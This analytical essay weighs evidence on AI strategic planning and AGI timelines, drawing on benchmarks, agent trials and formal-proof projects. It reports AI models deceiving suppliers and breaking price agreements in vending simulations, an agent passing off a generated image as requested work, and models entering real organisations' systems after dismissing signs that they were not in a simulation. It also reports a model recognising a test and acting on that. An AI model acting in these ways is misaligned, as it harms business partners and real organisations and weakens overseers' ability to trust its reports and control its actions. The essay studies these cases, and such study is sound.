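Andon Labs also has models compete at the same location. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a round in which three models could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Undercutting pays only if the others keep their prices up, so we would expect this behaviour from a model whose plan took its rivals into account, but also from one that forgot its promise.

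The September models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments under a policy it had written. Although this behaviour is unwelcome, the written policy is a small piece of evidence for strategic abstraction, because it is a general rule that the model made for itself. Deceiving suppliers is not necessarily a good strategy, since real suppliers talk to each other and some of them sue.

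Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, ranked only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, because the test's description says suppliers may cheat or go bust and customers may demand refunds. But it placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

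Its knowledge of the test should have been an advantage. Suppose sales q depend on the price p in the simple way

q = q₀ × (p / p₀)^(−e)

where e is the elasticity and q₀ is the number sold at the reference price p₀. If each item costs c and e is greater than 1, the most profitable price is

p = c × e / (e − 1)

With e at 3, a snack that costs $1 should sell for $1.50. If a large order cuts the cost to 60 cents, the best price falls to 90 cents and the maximum profit rises to about 2.8 times what it was. An agent that knew prices worked roughly this way had good reason to place large orders. Fable 5.2 apparently had the relevant facts but did not build a plan on them.

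The model's rank is weak evidence that it is worse at business than the models above it, because a model that had never read the paper might have behaved differently. This is also a problem for the benchmark, because later models will have read about it too.

### Real customers

Customers in real shops try things that no simulation includes. In mid-2025, as IntuitionLabs describes, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in a San Francisco office. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better record-keeping, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though customers could still persuade Claude to consider very bad deals.

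A newspaper's staff were harder to deal with. Futurism describes a kiosk in the newspaper's office, run by one agent while a second acted as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000 and were soon ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Here the agent did revise its plans, but it did so whenever someone gave it a reason, even a bad one, and keeping to a strategy partly depends on rejecting bad arguments.

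The AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. In spring 2025 the agents had to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000 in a month. Next they had to organise an event, which drew 23 people to a park in San Francisco. However, they needed a human volunteer and had spent hours on a mailing list that did not exist. Because the goals were broad and the agents dealt with real people, this was a better test of choosing sub-goals than a simulated shop. But the agents had an audience that wanted them to succeed, which an unknown charity campaign would not have.

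All these trials used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best. The trials show which difficulties a simulation can leave out, but they are poor evidence of how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would run the same shop.

### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of this kind:

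P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 0.86, a model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about three hours, and at 12% of tasks that take a working month (160 hours).

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours. The tests contained too few long tasks for a more precise estimate.

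A model's horizon measures how long a person would take to do the same tasks, so a horizon of one month doesn't show that the model could follow a strategy for a month. Claude Opus 4.7 needed less than ten minutes for robot-dog tasks that had taken one team of people about six hours, so a model may finish a "month-long" task in an afternoon. Most of the tasks used to measure horizons are also self-contained and scored by a program, and they don't include changes partway through, such as a competitor cutting its price.

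Longer tasks are not always harder for models, either. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models' success on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

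ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to test the opposite end of strategy, working out what the goal is. The score depends on how few moves the system needs compared with people. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that the blocks have to reach the coloured squares. If moving them there does nothing, the guess was wrong and the player needs another. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is therefore good evidence that a model can choose sub-goals unprompted and drop a failed assumption. But each game has fixed rules and an attainable goal, and a mistake wastes only a few moves.

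### Freelance work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI systems on 240 real projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

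When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, up from 17.9% for its predecessor. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Fable 5.2's gain alone shows that the model can do things that were impossible before.

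Fable 5.2's gain on remote work is large but not exceptional, measured by the share of earlier failures it removed. That share was 29% on the RLI and 35% on a test of operating a computer, where its score rose from 83.5% to 89.3%. DoNews infers that the model improved most on long tasks that use many tools. The raw scores do suggest this, since the computer-operation score rose by only 5.8 points, but a score that starts at 83.5% has little room to rise.

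To complete an RLI project, an agent has to make many decisions that the brief leaves open. For a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, it gets only a recorded voiceover and has to decide what to show, in what order and for how long. Completing such a project is evidence of planning, but the client has already decided that the company needs an advertisement and what it should achieve. The benchmark also excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. People most often have to revise a strategy in these kinds of work.

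Agents also tend to be too optimistic about their own work, according to the Center for AI Safety. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. Its 3D model was crude, so it supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead. A planner that overestimates its progress in this way will not know when to change course. These results predate Fable 5.2, which may judge its work better.

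Work inside an organisation seems to be harder for models than work for a client. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of employees. One likely reason is that employees know many things that nobody writes into a brief, such as why the last version of a chart confused readers.

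### Mollick's twenty minutes a month

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 a task closer to a strategic problem. He asked it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. It also compiled records of what cities already owned, how old it was and what they had paid for it. It proposed prices and a marketing plan, began scheduling the ongoing work, and asked whether it could send public records requests. It estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

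Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this at the end of a semester. The model generated the sub-goals itself, and they concern markets, budgets and rivals' lack of information, which are the kinds of things strategic abstraction deals with. Giving an estimate of success was also much more sensible than promising it.

But Mollick stopped the trial before the business opened, because he worried that it would take people's money without giving them something of quality. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet. The trial therefore shows that the model can form a strategy, but not whether it could hold one if the cities ignored its requests or no salesperson subscribed.

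He calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning it is general and often expert but falls well behind people in areas that are hard to predict. His definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks that someone can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and most whole jobs. Even by that definition, he considers Fable 5.2 only "almost" there. If AGI has to run a business consistently by itself, he thinks it has probably not arrived, though he would also question a person who promised to make him money for twenty minutes a month.

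Another of his trials shows more clearly what is missing. He asked for a website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of tests. When he complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. Each correction took only minutes, but the model noticed none of these problems by itself. Missing such problems matters more for a business than for a website, because customers who find a product boring rarely write to explain why. Mollick (2026) had written in *The Overhang* in September that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed", and in the Auden project that guidance came from a person who knew what the site was for.

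### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Research also requires strategy, since scientists have to decide which experiments are worth the money. Models appeared much better at this in one 2026 test than in another.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each problem, meaning it needed about 43% as much to reach the same result. The best models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

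*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin would be right in half the pairs, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so 60% is less than two standard errors better than guessing. The researchers estimated that people would agree with the verdicts 77% of the time, which means that the low score is not simply due to experts disagreeing with each other. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

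The difference probably comes from feedback. In *TasteVal*, each experiment produces a result that can inform the next choice, so a poor first idea soon shows up in the results. In *TASTE*, the model has to recognise the better idea before anyone has tried either. Its standard is also less solid, because it consists of experts' opinions, and some of the proposals they preferred might have failed.

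A firm choosing between two markets is in much the same position as a judge in *TASTE*. It may be able to run a small trial first, and the more it can learn from cheap trials, the more useful a model like Opus 5.5 would be. But a firm cannot run a cheap trial of a merger, and even when it can test markets cheaply, someone still has to choose which ones to try.

### New abstractions in mathematics

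The mathematics of 2026 shows that models can form some new concepts. This refutes critics who would attribute failures at such judgements to a complete inability to form them. In 2017 Constantin argued that nobody knew how to make neural networks reason about statements that begin "for all". Computer-checked proofs consist largely of such statements, and the checker rejects a proof if even one step does not follow.

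The Navier–Stokes result shows how much a solver has to invent. OpenAI's system proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The solver has to construct both the force and the flow, because the problem specifies neither. It must then find quantities that stay under control while the speeds grow without limit, and prove that they do. The system could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no such proof existed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's November models also solved two open problems in black hole physics.

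A new combination of published ideas that settles a famous problem is an abstraction, whether a model or a mathematician produces it. Critics can still object that the models recombined existing ideas, but mathematicians also work this way.

Such proofs also require sub-goals, because a long proof depends on many intermediate results, called lemmas, and a solver that chooses the wrong ones makes no progress. When Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they could take most of these sub-goals from the published proof, but a solver working on an open problem would have to find them itself.

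Mathematics does not test how well a model chooses its main goal or decides what to do when the meaning of that goal changes. Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, and a program could check each lemma, but no program can certify halfway through a product launch that a regulator is being persuaded. The definition of a fluid's velocity also stayed the same throughout the 88 hours of work, whereas the meaning of "customer" may change over a year.

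The mathematical results do not address Constantin's concern about goals that have to survive a change of concepts, but they make it much less plausible that the obstacle is a general inability to think abstractly. If a model invents the quantities needed for a new proof but does not notice that a website is dull, the more likely causes are a lack of feedback during training or of information about what people want.

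### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

An agent can also have a good plan but be wrong about the environment it is acting in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They came across signs that their environment was real, discounted them and continued the task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

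These cases show that a system that only emits tokens can affect the real world with only a network connection, even when no one intends it to. They are much weaker evidence of strategic abstraction, because the models misunderstood the most important fact about their situation.

How much the signs should have changed their view depends on how each one compares under the two possibilities:

odds of "real" after = odds of "real" before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

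Each L is how many times more likely a sign is in a real system than in a simulation. An agent that begins 99% sure it is in a simulation puts the odds that the system is real at 1 to 99. If it sees three independent signs, each five times more likely in a real system, the odds become 125 to 99, and it should think the system is more likely real than not. An agent that dismisses each sign as a realistic detail added by the test's designers sets every L close to 1 and stays about 99% sure it is in a simulation.

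That explanation has some basis, since designers try to make simulations realistic. But even a 10% chance of harming a real organisation is reason enough for an agent to stop and ask. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as the company's own security failures. Motivated reasoning fits the calculation well, because believing in the simulation allowed the models to finish what they had started. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

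The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the same weakness appeared in a harmless form when Fable 5.2 ran its simulated vending machine. The model correctly guessed that it was in a simulation, and it became so suspicious of its suppliers and customers that it ran the business badly.

Unlike most people, a model can reasonably ask whether the shop it manages exists, because developers often train and test models in simulations. In both cases, though, the model would have done better to act as if everything were real. It would have ordered enough stock to get a wholesale price and left other organisations' computers alone.

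## Do the gains come from added parts or from the model itself?

A developer who wanted Fable 5.2 to run its vending machine better could train the model further or add a part, such as a program that works out the most profitable order size. Supporters of components and of scaling disagree about which has brought more of the progress so far. Many results can't settle the disagreement because a record score often comes from a new model and a new scaffold used together.

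### A comparison that would separate them

To find out what each contributes, one can keep the scaffold fixed and change the model, then keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. Imagine that two models try the same planning problems, with and without a separate planner:

| | Without planner | With planner | Gain from planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| New model | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

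The planner is worth 30 points to the old model but only 5 to the new one, so no single figure measures its contribution. Statisticians call the difference between the two gains the interaction:

(65 − 60) − (50 − 20) = −25

A negative interaction suggests that the new model has learned to do much of what the planner does, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. A positive interaction would mean that the better model benefits more from the planner, as Smart and Clowes expect with tools.

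Such comparisons can mislead. If the new model already scores 95% alone, the planner can add at most five points. A fixed scaffold can also favour the model its developers wrote it for. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable, and that removing them may improve its work. A scaffold that runs a model ten times should also be compared with the same model given ten times the computation.

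### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem comes closer to this comparison than most published results. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check the logic, and including every step that mathematicians skip as obvious. People expected formalising a proof this complex to take years.

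Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed the formalization in 11 days in August 2026. They ran an internal research model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. In several earlier attempts, which failed, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work.

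The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent that had lost its place could look up which statements still needed a proof and were ready to work on. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents could find and reuse earlier results. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so many agents could work without editing the same file.

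According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and their only Lean was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, following a published version of Wiles's argument. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

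Prove2Me therefore seems to have made a failing project succeed, though it contains no theory of how to prove anything. It only exchanged messages with the model, the kind of component that looked least likely to supply a missing ability. However, Anthropic did not run the two arrangements side by side, so the evidence is a before-and-after comparison.

### The same theorem in 29 hours

In November Anthropic repeated the project with a newer model and without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of the model finished in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

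Each agent had its own virtual machine with a command line, a file editor, Lean and Lean's library of mathematics. The agents shared a code repository and an ordinary database. Anthropic appointed one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers, but left them to organise the work. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, so a general tool did much of what Prove2Me had been designed to do.

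The headline comparison of 11 days with 29 hours exaggerates what the new model contributed. The second project was about nine times faster, and a short calculation shows where the speed came from:

August: 6 billion tokens / 264 hours ≈ 23 million tokens an hour

November: 2 billion tokens / 28.7 hours ≈ 70 million tokens an hour

The November team needed a third as many tokens and produced them three times as fast. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 generates text at most 30% faster than Fable 5.1, so most of the speedup must have come from using many more agents.

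The November team may have used fewer tokens because its model was better, but it also had a head start. Anthropic gave it 59 intermediate milestones to prove, the definitions used in them, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved. Because the team did not have to choose the route itself, it had fewer dead ends to explore. The run is therefore a better test of proving and coordination than of planning.

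### A thousand agents that got stuck

Anthropic also ran 1,000 agents on Claude Opus 5.5. DoNews reports that they had completed 26% of the task after 18 hours and 27% after 30, and then made no further progress. The article implies that the set-up was the same as for Fable 5.2. If so, only the model changed, and this is the comparison needed to tell whether the gains come from the model or from added parts.

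The Opus 5.5 team probably would not have finished with more time. It gained one percentage point in its last 12 hours, and even at that pace, the remaining 73 points would have taken another 36 days. Anthropic's figures cover one run of each model, so luck may have affected the results, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 27% and a finished proof.

| Model | Scaffold | Result |
|---|---|---|
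| Claude, early attempts | Before Prove2Me | Agents lost track of the project |
| Internal model, similar to Fable 5.1 | Prove2Me, dozens of agents, occasional human direction | Finished in 11 days |
| Opus 5.5 | General tools, 1,000 agents | 27% after 30 hours, then stuck |
| Fable 5.2, early version | General tools, 1,000 agents, milestones and 47 lemmas | Finished in 28.7 hours |

The two middle rows are evidence against crediting the model alone. DoNews reports that Opus 5.5 scores 59 and Fable 5.1 scores 49 on Artificial Analysis's general index of intelligence. So a model that was probably weaker by this measure finished the proof with Prove2Me, while a stronger one got stuck without it. However, the August team also had more time and some human direction, and a general index may not predict well which model can sustain work on a huge proof.

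Two more runs would answer much of this question. If Opus 5.5 could finish with Prove2Me, the platform would be providing something the model lacks. If Fable 5.2 were no faster with Prove2Me than without it, the newer model would be able to do the platform's part by itself.

One part was essential in every run. The August proof depends on 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, the chance that all of them were correct would be

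0.999^29,511 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹³

or less than one in a trillion. Lean makes the proof trustworthy, and no plausible improvement in the model would make a checker unnecessary for a proof of this length.

Computing resources also mattered. Before Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine, it ran teams of about 100 agents on a single shared one and had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. A developer who saw only those runs might have mistaken these shortages for a weakness in the agents.

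### The same model with better memory or more colleagues

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, is a cleaner test of scaffolds. An adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% without any change to the model. But the adapter only preserved ideas about the games that Astra had already produced.

This also makes comparisons between models unreliable. 凤凰网's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 81% on the benchmark. That is well above one of Astra's scores and well below the other, so ranking the two models requires knowing that they used equivalent harnesses.

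*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested a different simple part, a shared folder where agents with no assigned roles could write down what they had found for the others to read. On ARC-AGI-3, a team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents about four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams also reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could solve.

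A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a game requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. An agent working alone solves the game 1% of the time, so ten independent agents have only about a 10% chance that any of them will solve it. If the ten share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries, and the chance becomes

(1 − 0.9¹⁰)² ≈ 0.42

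It would take about 55 independent agents to do as well.

Teams also did better on problems that people had already worked on. Four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents had to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits. Their program was 1,957 bytes and 99.4% accurate. The best of four independent agents produced one of 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes. In a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, four Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, while the best earlier score was 0.894.

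The shared folder, like AlphaGo Zero's tree search, shows that added parts can bring new abilities, at least if we judge ability by which tasks a system can complete. But such parts have limits. In Park and colleagues' tests on ARC-AGI-3, even 33 communicating Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved only 8% of the public tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Astra's score depends on how many moves it used and Park and colleagues counted solved tasks, but the newer model evidently made a much larger difference than 32 extra agents.

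Park and colleagues also found that independent agents can do better when computation is limited or progress is hard to measure, as it often is in business.

### What a team costs

Adding agents is expensive even when it works. Katrina Drozdov's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) compares single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent hands parts of the task to other agents and assembles their results. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

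Drozdov suggests considering an alternative, letting one agent think for longer, but that has limits too. DoNews reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at its second-highest effort setting, at a cost of $14.19 a task. At the highest setting, it scored 45.6% and cost $44.70 a task. Anthropic attributes the lower score to the model deliberating too much and sometimes running out of time.

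Agents can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of people sharing a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about what others wanted, and some teams stalled as they grew.

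The remedies were small added parts. In the food-order setting, the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than running them again. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a likely reason. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but they have trouble dealing with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The 1,000 agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had a single goal, a lead and a checker, so their success is weak evidence of how well a thousand agents would run a company whose departments have different goals.

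### Robot skill and coding skill

For robots, the evidence suggests that the gains come from changes inside the model. The RoboDojo tests ruled out better controls as the reason GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.5, but they did not show whether Astra was more capable in general or had been trained with robots.

Playground examined this question by comparing 21 language models' ratings in the Robot Intelligence Index with their average standing on 13 coding benchmarks. Most of these models control a robot by writing code, so their skill with robots should depend on their skill at coding. The results mostly matched this expectation, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. At 0.81, a model's two ranks typically differ by about four places.

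Playground then fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October and checked where the newer ones fell:

| Model | Rating above the coding trend | Odds compared with those the trend predicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 points | 9 times |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 237 points | 4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 points | 3 times |

Sol's figure is the least reliable, because it rests on a single robot benchmark. Astra was about 400 to 550 points above the trend on every coding benchmark that listed it, while earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the trend. General intelligence doesn't explain the gap either. When Playground accounted for Artificial Analysis's intelligence index as well as coding, Astra was still 362 points above the trend and Fable 5.2 was 186 points above it.

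Comparing two pairs of models makes the anomaly easier to see. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84 and the robot rating rose by 70 points, or 3.5 points per percentile. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by only 7, but the robot rating rose by 317 points, compared with the 25 or so expected at Gemini's rate.

Playground believes that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robots by giving them extra training on robot tasks, but concedes that public results cannot yet establish the cause. The pattern fits this explanation. Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro are also recent but stayed close to the trend, and a general advance in AI would probably have lifted them too.

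Better vision could also explain the gains, at least for Fable 5.2. DoNews lists its score on simulated RoboDojo tasks as 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, and its score on reading charts as 73.4%, up from 44.8%. Each gain closed 52% of the predecessor's gap to 100%. Reading charts doesn't require robot training, but better vision would raise both scores, and Playground's adjustments for coding and general intelligence might not account for it.

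In its launch announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even on robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". The improvement could come from better vision or from training on other robot tasks that carried over to new ones.

Targeted training would differ from both adding parts and plain scaling. The finished model has no separate robot module that a developer could remove, but someone had to decide that the model should learn about robots. This would still be consistent with the bitter lesson, which is an argument against building in solutions but not against choosing what a system should practise.

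Whether such training leads to general intelligence depends on how far it carries over. If practice with one pair of arms makes a model better with an unfamiliar humanoid, developers may need only a broad sample of tasks, as Amodei expects. If the model has to practise separately with every new machine, Patel's complaint about teaching one skill after another applies to robots too.

### Crediting parts, scale and training

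Most of the gains in reliability and memory come from added parts. Lean made very long proofs trustworthy, the ARC-AGI-3 adapter preserved Astra's reasoning, and a shared folder let agents use each other's discoveries. Prove2Me, the most specialised part, has proved the least durable. It seemed indispensable in August, but three months later a better model managed with a database instead, although that model started with milestones from the earlier proof.

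Fable 5.2's ability to keep a thousand-agent project moving seems to have come from the model, since Opus 5.5 lacked it in what was apparently the same scaffold. Whether it came from scale is less clear, because the two models may differ in size, data and the tasks they practised, and the comparison does not separate these. The same uncertainty applies to most gains between one model and the next. These gains are good evidence that training can produce abilities without new components, but weaker evidence that more of the same training is enough.

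Robot control improved along with general coding ability until the autumn of 2026. The leading models' recent jump is probably due in part to targeted training, though the main alternative explanation is better vision.

None of these comparisons tests strategic abstraction on its own. In the August run, the agents divided an enormous task into thousands of smaller ones, which is part of that ability, but people had chosen the goal and mathematicians had already published how to reach it. A fair test would have several models run the same business for a year, each with and without a separate planner, and would change market conditions halfway through.

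## What the missing abilities imply for AGI timelines

Forecasters must decide whether AGI requires robotics before they can predict when it will arrive. The website Metaculus, which combines its members' predictions, has one AGI question with a robotics requirement and one without.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has no robotics requirement. To count as "weakly general", a system must hold a convincing conversation, do school mathematics and learn an old video game. In September 2025, the median forecast was 16 April 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 10 January 2026 and a quarter after 19 May 2030.

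The other version includes a harder conversation test, benchmarks of knowledge and programming, and a robotics task such as assembling a detailed model car from written instructions. When GPT-4o and o3 were among the best systems, the median forecast for this version was mid-2030, according to Longterm Wiki. The middle half of the forecast ran from 2026 to 2039.

The two medians are about three years apart, but the robot requirement does not explain the whole gap, because the other tests are also harder. Both medians predate the robot results of late 2026. They are a better guide to how much forecasters thought a robot would matter than to when a system will pass.

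Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a version of the harder question on another forecasting site, requires a single system that applies to many problems, so a collection of separate programs for each test would not qualify. Developers don't have to demonstrate the system publicly for the question to resolve if they credibly state that it meets the criteria. Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived would not count, because he named no criteria.

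Neither question tests strategic abstraction. Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could pass every benchmark and still not be agentic enough to replace human workers. The question involving the robot could therefore resolve years before any system can run a company.

The wording of a question can change a forecast even more than including robotics does. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but by 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Both questions include physical work, so robotics cannot explain the 69-year gap. Most likely, people find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than to imagine machines replacing everyone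 in an occupation, such as surgery.

### A model of the date

A simple model shows how a shortage of physical skill would affect the date. Suppose AI matches people at digital work at date D, and would match them at physical work at a later date P if research continued at today's pace. From D onwards, AI makes the remaining research s times faster, except for a share f that nobody can speed up, such as building hardware and trying it in real places. AI then matches people at physical work at

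date = D + (P − D) × (f + (1 − f) / s)

With the invented values D = 2028, P = 2038 and s = 5, ten years of research remain in 2028. If f is 0.3, three years' worth of that research still takes three years, and the other seven years' worth, done five times as fast, takes 1.4. The work then finishes 4.4 years later, in mid-2032. The table gives the date for other values.

| Share that cannot be sped up | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s without limit |
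|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 2033 | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 |
| f = 0.3 | mid-2034 | mid-2032 | late 2031 | 2031 |
| f = 0.7 | mid-2036 | mid-2035 | early 2035 | 2035 |

If f is 0.7, infinitely fast researchers would bring the date forward by only about seven months more than researchers who are five times faster would. Reducing f from 0.7 to 0.3 would bring it forward by more than three years. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same logic to programmers. If they spend half their time on work other than coding, and writing more code cannot make up for doing less of that work, then no coding tool can more than double their output.

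If AGI is defined by cognitive tasks alone, it arrives at D. The rest of the formula matters only for definitions that include physical tasks, such as Byrnes's, which includes handling an unfamiliar robot. The formula also assumes that physical work comes last. If robots improved so fast that P came before D, digital work would determine when AGI arrives.

### How much AI is speeding up research

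The best evidence about s comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

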